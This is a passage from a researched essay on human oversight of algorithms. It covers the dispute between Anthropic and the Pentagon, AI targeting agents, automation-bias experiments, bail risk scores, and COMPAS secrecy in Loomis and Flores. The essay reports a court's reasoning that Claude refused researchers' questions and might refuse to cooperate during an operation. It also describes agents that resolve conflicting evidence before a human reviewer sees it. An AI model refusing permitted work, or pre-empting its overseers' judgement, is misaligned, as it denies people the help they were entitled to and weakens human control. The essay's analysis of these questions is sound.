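The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses", while the company wanted exceptions for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic, quoted in Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, said it wanted the weapons exception because current models are not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. On 27 February, the day before the strike, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. The formal decision followed on 3 March.

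Two courts have since reached opposite results under two different laws. In August a California court held one designation invalid, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority reasoned that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority therefore thought it reasonable to fear that lives would be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, even though Anthropic had no hostile intent.

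Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court's past decisions suggest it will probably agree to a rehearing.

The legal fight is about a supplier's right to set limits, while critics ask whether this limit protects anyone from a careless approval. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, accepts that refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons may be ethically valuable, but objects that it makes the mere presence of an approving human look like the main safeguard. The Minab strike supports her objection. People selected the school, approved it and launched the missiles, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would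 not have prevented the strike.

Anthropic's reason for its rule also applies to cases the rule doesn't cover. A model too unreliable to choose targets alone is just as unreliable when a reviewer approves everything it proposes. In the company's defence, a ban on weapons that fire without approval is fairly easy to write into a contract, whereas a supplier outside a classified network could hardly verify whether each approval involved any thought. The ban can be worth having even if it covers only part of the problem.

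Villar argues that tools which generate target profiles give the operator a finished conclusion without the context needed to judge whether an attack is lawful. She exempts software that only displays the information gathered and leaves the operator to interpret it. The distinction is sensible, but her claim that an operator who receives a profile cannot judge it seems too strong. An analyst with access to other sources and a reason to consult them can spend a day checking a name and judge it well.

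Language-model agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, could make it harder for a human reviewer to exercise judgement. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how an agent might combine a drone video that shows four vehicles, a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted message about fuel for a different number of trucks. Older software would typically show the commander the reading with the highest confidence. An agent could decide which source to trust, send another sensor to look, and present a single coherent account. That account might be more accurate, but by the time the reviewer sees it, the agent has already settled the questions on which she could have exercised judgement.

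Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake, although she considers a ban unrealistic. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with them, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

The US House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would at least bring target lists under the same policy as the weapons. The bill was not yet law in October.

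### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies, mostly for civilian government. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies permit risky tools on condition that a person oversees them.
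2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this job well.
3. The condition therefore leaves the tool's flaws in place, while making its use look safe.
4. Agencies and vendors can then adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and point to the human when something goes wrong.

The second step depends on experiments in which judges and other users often failed to correct a tool's mistakes. If it holds, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because a legislature that knew nobody would catch the errors might refuse to allow the tool at all. The condition that Wisconsin's highest court set for COMPAS in the Loomis case is reassuring only if judges weigh the score against other evidence. Villar similarly calls the legitimacy that targeting software gains from human approval an illusion.

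Green wants to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The natural reply is that people oversee badly because they work in bad conditions, which institutions can improve. A screen could show the date of the newest image and any conflict between sources, and hide the recommendation until the reviewer has entered her own view. Training could cover what the software leaves unchecked. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies sent to a person. Such a check might well have saved the school in Minab.

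The reply is right that Green's second step describes people under existing conditions, not a fixed limit of human ability. But a new automatic check may encourage staff to stop looking for themselves, as some apparently did when they trusted Maven to flag old data. Better screens and courses also do little for an officer who is afraid to refuse.

Allowing more time is the improvement that most reduces the tools' value to armies, which buy them largely to save time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a system designed for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with a country like China, where the pace and scale would be very different. He may be right about moving targets in such a war, but the school was a fixed building whose walls had been visible from space for almost a decade.

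Human review starts from a better position in court than in military targeting. A bail judge who hears 60 cases in five hours has five minutes for each, but a defence lawyer may point out that a missed hearing on the defendant's record was a clerical error. The lawyer has independent information and a strong reason to use it. People inside a building on a target list have no equivalent advocate. A civilian-harm team comes closest, so its absence at Minab was more serious than the loss of one more person to sign off on the strike.

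Green's remedy and the reply are compatible, since an institution that believes its training and interfaces work can test them with planted errors before relying on them. If its reviewers catch most of the errors while working at the speed the job will require, the institution has good grounds to call their approval a safeguard. A military could run such a test on old target files, including some for sites that have since become schools or clinics, without revealing anything to an enemy. No army is known to have published the results of such a test.

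## How people respond to algorithmic recommendations

In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to failures in the missile's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

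People can defer to a tool when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. They can also disregard it when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Defenders of human review hope for selective overriding, in which reviewers mostly follow the tool but overrule it when they have good evidence that it is wrong.

Observers cannot easily tell these behaviours apart. A judge who overrides 40% of recommendations may be ignoring the tool or catching its mistakes. To find out which, a researcher needs to know the right answer and what the judge would have decided without the tool. Laboratory experiments can supply both, but their participants are usually students or members of the public. Studies of courts observe real judges, but nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released.

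### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow worthless advice. Participants saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

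The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot had also told them it could make mistakes. Most participants still changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 American adults, online |
| Correct before the advice | 72% | 65% |
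| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65% of those with a plain machine that answered in a text box. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill on a robot's advice.

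Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not learn that its advice was random. Someone who is unsure and believes her adviser is usually right should change her mind. The participants' mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was competent.

The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people trust machines more than they trust each other. The task was also a memory test that did not resemble any real targeting procedure, and the researchers did not recruit soldiers.

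In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then gave them a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

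The cadets seem to have responded more to the advice than to its source, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference between sources. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. Since the dilemma has no agreed answer, a change of mind does not count as an error.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

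Participants changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI system, the estimated chance of a change was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Confidence in their own ability mattered too. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

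These figures include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so they are not directly comparable with those of Holbrook and colleagues. Not every change is a sign of bias, since some of the advice was right. The survey is better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of how often following it leads to a mistake.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the advice 3.9% of the time, and the civilians 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimates are about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers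 nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was still in training, but whether the adviser was a machine made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they treat this as algorithm aversion. This figure is less convincing because it seems to count people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. It includes anyone who did not change their answer after correct advice, and the 516 rounds analysed for the cadets are almost exactly the number expected if rounds in which the advice matched their first answer were included.

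The cadets' lower rate of deference is encouraging for armies, but it is based on only 20 of their mistakes. Military training may explain the lower deference, but the comparison cannot establish that, because the civilians took the survey three years earlier, in nine countries, and got 52% right in the practice rounds against the cadets' 77%. The cadets were also not yet officers, and no commander was waiting for their answers.

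### Military personnel and a replica targeting tool

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the largest experimental study of how soldiers respond to algorithmic recommendations. It covers two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real military targeting tool. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed strong algorithm aversion, the reverse of the over-reliance that critics fear, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the tool's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

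*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system, but more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

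This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But Shereshevsky describes a comparison between two sources of information, and people who trust human officers more than software may still approve too many bad targets from both. Only a test with planted errors would show whether reviewers correct the software.

The result on explanations needs the same caution. Closing the gap helps if the tool's recommendations are right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation could make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

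In some situations the tool may not matter much. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) describes Australian experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Software labelled the objects for some decisions but not others. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. However, armies have more reason to want such software for unclear scenes, and we cannot infer its effect there from this result.

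### The Dane County trial

The best experiment on a court tool ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the points-based bail score that Daniel received earlier, changed judges' decisions. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge saw the score and its recommendation only in even-numbered cases. This made the two groups comparable, much as a coin toss would have.

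The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the defence lawyer also described the defendant's job, family and time in the area (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The score was therefore only one of several sources of information, and the judge was free to ignore it.

In the team's analysis of the first 1,891 cases, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

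*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone. The choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return. In 20.7% of the cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge chose a signature bond although the tool would have recommended cash bail. It was less common for the judge to choose cash bail when the tool would have recommended a signature bond. The researchers found that seeing the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate, and that following the recommendations automatically would generally have been less accurate than the judge deciding alone.

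The tool performed poorly partly because of where officials had set its threshold. Most defendants stay out of trouble, so a tool that recommends cash bail more often than judges do will recommend it for more people who do not need it. The same scores might have looked better with a more lenient threshold. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial's data to search for a better recommendation rule that is as transparent as the original.

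One weakness of the trial is that the same judges handled cases with and without scores. They may have learned from the scores which kinds of defendants the tool rated as risky and applied this to the other cases, which would make the scores' effect look smaller. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, which is some evidence that people can carry over what they learn from a tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design can change the effect it measures.

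Dane County is also a single jurisdiction with its own judges and local rules. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that the PSA has since had a second randomised trial, in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information available to the judges.

### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, though judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail, but judges released only 29% this way at the first decision.

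The law changed how judges set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new crimes before trial also increased. Stevenson compared time periods rather than randomly chosen cases, so other changes in Kentucky could have affected the results. Still, the return to old habits is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges defer to any number they are shown.

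Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges received scores for people convicted of certain felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) compares sentences before and after the state introduced the scores. Sentences became longer for defendants with high scores and shorter for those with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

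Virginia's judges systematically sentenced young defendants more leniently than the scores suggested. These overrides may have been poor predictions, because young people reoffend more often. But judges have long been lenient with young people because they consider them less blameworthy, so an override can be a worse prediction of reoffending and still produce an appropriate sentence. The study can show that judges and the tool disagreed about young defendants, but it cannot settle what sentences those defendants deserved.

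### Who gets the benefit of an override

Overrides can also bring back a bias that the tool was supposed to limit. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that, under Kentucky's 2011 law, judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the new default more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in who got bail without having to pay.

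Albright's comparison controls for the facts in the records, but a judge may know something the records leave out, so the comparison cannot prove that race caused each difference. It does show that the same recommendation can lead to unequal decisions, so an audit of the score alone would miss part of the disparity.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, is the most direct study of whether overrides improve decisions. They relied on the near-random assignment of judges to bail cases in a large American city, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York, and compared each judge's results with those of an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

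When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the weaker judges overreacted to striking events in a defendant's case.

This result need not contradict the one from Dane County, where judges did better than the tool, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang held the release rate fixed, so the algorithm could not do worse simply because its threshold was too strict. In Dane County, the recommendations reflected the tool's own threshold, and judges were right to resist some of the severity. A judge may therefore be better than a tool at choosing how strict to be overall but worse at choosing which defendants to be strict with.

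### Why judges override and laboratory participants defer

Part of the difference comes from the information people have. Participants in Holbrook's experiment had a fading memory of a symbol, while a bail judge has a police report and may hear from a defence lawyer. Participants who resisted the robot had been 66% confident in their first answers, compared with 49% for those who gave in. The nine-country survey found the same link between success in practice and resistance to advice. Judges have years of practice and plenty of confidence, but the overrides that were no better than random suggest their confidence often exceeds their ability.

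More time helps people only if they can use it to check something. Holbrook's participants could look at the final photograph for as long as they liked, but it no longer had a symbol on it. In the aircraft task, the limit of seven or ten seconds did constrain participants. Judges often have only a few minutes for a bail hearing, but they can ask questions, which neither experiment allowed.

Holbrook's participants received no feedback, so they had no reason to stop trusting the robot. Judges, by contrast, hear about some of their mistakes, mainly when someone they released commits a serious crime, but they never learn which of the people they detained would have caused no trouble. A judge who learns only from mistaken releases will tend to override lenient recommendations, as happened in Kentucky.

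Higher stakes can make people more or less willing to follow a recommendation. The Israeli personnel became more averse to the tool when a strike would cause more collateral damage. In Holbrook's experiments, most people still followed random advice after being reminded that children could die, but no lives were actually at risk, and laboratory participants don't have careers at stake.

The most important difference may be who gets blamed for a mistake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright found that an explicit recommendation to be lenient made Kentucky judges more lenient in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the score itself. One explanation is that if the defendant later hurts someone, the judge can say she followed the official advice.

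The same incentive could make targeting staff defer more than judges do. An officer who approves a recommended target can point to the system if the strike goes wrong, while one who rejects it may have to explain why a fighter escaped. A commander could reverse this by asking officers to explain their approvals. No experiment seems to have tested this with targeting staff, but one would be fairly easy to run.

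The wish to avoid blame does not explain everything, however. In Dane County, judges were more lenient than the tool, although leniency exposed them to criticism. Local officials there had set stricter recommendations than Kentucky's law did, so judges in both places may have kept to their usual practice.

### When a human check improves on the machine

A reviewer can make a tool's results worse by rejecting recommendations that were right. As before, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches. If *r* is the share of right recommendations that she rejects, her review increases the number of correct decisions only if:

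*ec* > (1 − *e*)*r*

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones prevents five mistakes. If she also rejects a tenth of the right ones, she adds nine mistakes, leaving 86 correct decisions, compared with 90 if she had approved everything. If she rejects recommendations at random, she rejects the same share of right and wrong ones, so she makes the results worse whenever the tool is right more than half the time. Most judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang were in roughly this position.

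But the two mistakes may not be equally bad. If *F* is again the harm of acting against the wrong person and *N* the harm of leaving the right person alone, the review reduces total harm when *ecF* is greater than (1 − *e*)*rN*. If killing a civilian is four times as bad as sparing a fighter, the five prevented strikes on civilians outweigh the nine missed fighters by 20 to nine. A reviewer who often makes mistakes can therefore still reduce harm if she can only stop strikes.

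Bail judges can do more than veto a harmful recommendation, because they can also jail people whom the tool would have released. Kentucky's judges mostly used their discretion this way. The claim that human review protects people from the machine is therefore stronger when reviewers can only veto harm than when they can also add it. The claim still fails if reviewers almost never use their veto, and the laboratory results show how easily that could happen when they have no evidence of their own.

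### From courts to targeting staff

The court studies give armies reason to doubt that experience alone makes people good at overriding an algorithm. Bail judges are experienced, legally trained and independent of the company that made the tool, yet most did not improve on the algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them in individual cases. An intelligence officer with less time and less independent information than a judge is unlikely to do better on average, although the best reviewers may do much better than the rest.

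The finding that judges often resist recommendations is much harder to transfer to military targeting. Judges sit in public, have secure positions and usually do not answer to a superior who wants more detentions quickly. The recommendations they receive also often seem wrong to them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A good targeting tool could therefore get less scrutiny than a mediocre bail score, even though each of its errors may kill someone.

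An army's procedures may also matter more than the psychology of the person using the tool. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, commanders' attitudes and staff evaluation criteria determine whether people exercise judgement or treat it as a delay. Kahn and colleagues note that soldiers can rely too much on a tool because their orders tell them to. They think the early reports that Lavender's users had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the tool's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, better training for analysts would have changed little, because commanders had already decided how much error to accept.

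Experiments also begin by showing people a recommendation, so they cannot measure the problem Davidovic describes, in which software resolves conflicts in the evidence before anyone sees it. Frequent overrides would not reveal this problem either, because reviewers can reject only what they are shown.

Researchers could identify the best bail judges because courts record what released defendants go on to do. An army would need to establish whether each proposed target was genuine, including those its reviewers rejected, to identify its best reviewers.

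## Secrecy and the ability to contest a score

Reviewers catch more of a tool's mistakes when someone else points them out, and in court that person is often the defendant. But defendants can correct a false entry in their records only if they can see it, and they can show that the error matters only if they know how it affected their scores.

### Three causes of opacity

A score can be opaque because the model is too complex to explain, because a company treats the formula as a trade secret, or because a government has classified it.

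| Cause | What stays hidden | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Why the model gave this result, even from its developers | A simpler model, or tests that change one input at a time |
| Trade secret | The formula and data, which the company knows | A court order, or a contract that requires disclosure |
| Classification | The formula, the data and often the fact that anyone used the tool | Reviewers with security clearance, and publication of whatever would not help an enemy |

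Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A court can order a company to hand over a neural network with millions of parameters, but it cannot make the company explain a score if nobody knows how the network produced it. A simpler formula would not help a defendant if the vendor kept it secret.

The Public Safety Assessment has none of these problems, because its points are public. If Daniel's missed hearing was a clerical error, he can work out that he should have six points instead of seven toward his new-arrest score, which lowers that score from 5 to 4. Someone with a COMPAS score can correct the same error but can't tell how much it changed the score.

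Washington Monthly describes a New York prisoner who had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a home waiting for him. The parole board denied him parole and cited his "high risk" COMPAS score. Neither he nor the board knew how the software had calculated the score.

### State v. Loomis

The leading case on secret scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The other charges were dismissed, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

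A report prepared for the judge included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violence. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

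Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A psychologist testified for him that judges did not know how COMPAS compared a defendant with other people, or whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

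Loomis made three claims, and the state's highest court rejected all of them:

- **Accuracy.** Loomis said that he could not check whether his sentence rested on accurate information, because Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighed its factors. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on the basis of a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin court answered that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the entry that police had arrested him 12 times.
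- **An individual sentence.** Loomis objected that COMPAS relied on data about groups. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score could be unlawful, but held that a judge could consider it alongside other evidence.
- **Sex.** Loomis argued that a court may not sentence a man more harshly for being a man. The court replied that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, and that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

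The court's answer on accuracy is the weakest. *Gardner* concerned facts that a defendant had no chance to deny or explain. Loomis could deny that he had 12 arrests, but he had no way to argue that COMPAS gave them too much weight. The court conceded that the scores did not show how the software used his answers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the court never addressed his inability to examine how much each answer counted.

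Secrecy also prevented either side from proving to the court how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men.

### The limits and the warnings

The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use its scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. But the court allowed judges to use low scores to divert people from prison, which is hard to distinguish from using scores to decide who goes there.

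Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

- the vendor has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool uses a national sample that nobody had checked against Wisconsin's population, and it needs regular updating;
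- COMPAS was developed for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She admitted that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

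Critics doubted from the start that warnings would help. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) reports that the legal scholar Danielle Citron called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted", partly because people tend to rely on automated decisions. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green points out that the court contradicted itself. It upheld the sentence because the score had supposedly made no difference, but it also praised such tools for improving outcomes, which they can do only if they affect decisions.

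Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants judged 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. According to the abstract published by Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Wording the warnings more plainly made no real difference. Participants followed the software less often when they saw strong graphical warnings, received feedback and had an incentive to be right, but mostly in cases where its advice was closer to the truth.

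The participants were not judges and decided bail rather than sentences, so Wisconsin judges might respond differently. But the result is unsurprising, because the warnings include no guidance on how to adjust the scores. A judge who learns that COMPAS may overrate minority defendants still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4.

### Later rulings on access

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records. This left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

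In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York went further than Wisconsin's court had. The plaintiffs were serving life sentences for crimes they had committed as juveniles, and the parole board had refused to release them. New York's rules require the board to consider COMPAS scores. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and had a high score for violence, although his conviction dated from when he was 13. The plaintiffs alleged that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against them, while the Constitution required the board to give them a real chance to show that they had matured.

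Northpointe had already disclosed that age affected the scores, but not how much. In February 2021 the court ordered it to give the plaintiffs' lawyers the statistical models behind two of its risk scores and the data on the people it used for comparison. The company then tried to keep the material from the plaintiffs' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who had said Northpointe should be put out of business. It claimed giving her access would threaten its existence.

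The court let Rudin see the material. She had never worked for a competitor and had agreed under oath to keep it confidential, and the lawyers could not understand it without her. The court also noted that trade secrets are not absolutely protected. Any damage to Northpointe would be financial, and an injunction or compensation could usually remedy it.

This deals with trade secrecy much better than a warning label does, but it has limits. The order settled who could see the evidence but left open whether the board's use of COMPAS was constitutional. The plaintiffs could not see the models, and nobody could publish them. The case had also been going on for more than three years, far longer than a defendant can wait for a bail hearing.

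Courts have disagreed about access to another kind of forensic software, which calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015 a California appeals court overturned an order that would have let a murder defendant examine one program's source code under a protective order. A federal judge later released the code of a different program used by New York City's crime laboratory, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*.

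In *Weaponization of Trade Secret Law*, Chan (2024) criticises the law for keeping COMPAS's source code from Loomis. But the source code alone might not have been enough to contest his score. *Flores* suggests that a defence expert also needs the comparison data to check whether the tool suits someone like the defendant.

### Why a person should be able to answer

The argument for a right to contest a score can be set out as follows:

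1. Officials who take away someone's liberty owe him a decision based on true facts and relevant reasons.
2. He often knows things that would expose a mistake, and he has the strongest motive to look for one.
3. He can use that knowledge only if he learns the grounds for the decision and can answer them before officials act.
4. Therefore officials should not act against him on grounds that they keep secret from him.

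Wisconsin case law supports the second step. In *State v. Skaff* (1989), an appeals court reasoned that nobody is better placed than the defendant to refute, explain or add to a sentencing report.

This argument is about accuracy, so it is weaker when the defendant's record is correct and his score is well made. He may still feel that a court owes him an explanation before it imprisons him, but that is a separate claim about respect.

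How much a person needs to know to contest a score depends on the kind of mistake. He can spot a false entry in his record if he sees the inputs. To show that the formula gives too much weight to youth, or that the comparison group is wrong, he needs the formula, the data and probably an expert. Few defendants can afford an expert, but if the formula were published, a researcher who found a flaw could help everyone the tool had scored.

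### The target of a strike

A man on a target list gets no hearing. An army cannot do what the third step of the argument requires, because a man who was told of a planned attack could hide. The first two steps still apply, since he may be a civilian and may have an innocent explanation that no analyst has considered. If anything, they are stronger here because his life is at stake.

Military detainees are an intermediate case. Deeks notes that American forces detained at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that international law requires states to review periodically whether to release certain detainees. She expects armies to adopt algorithms for these reviews. A detainee cannot escape by learning why the army thinks he is dangerous, so the argument for letting him contest that judgment is much closer to the one for a prisoner seeking parole.

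Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom SKYNET ranked highly, tried to contest his position in an American court. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the judge dismissed his claims because he had not plausibly shown that he was on a list of people to kill. The judge let the case of his fellow plaintiff continue. This was Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly survived several strikes in Syria. The judge dismissed Kareem's case in 2019 after the government invoked state secrets, and in 2021 an appeals court ruled that he had not plausibly shown that the United States was targeting him. A person must therefore offer evidence that he is on a secret list before a court will consider whether he belongs there.

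Somebody else would have to contest the decision for him, and there are four main candidates.

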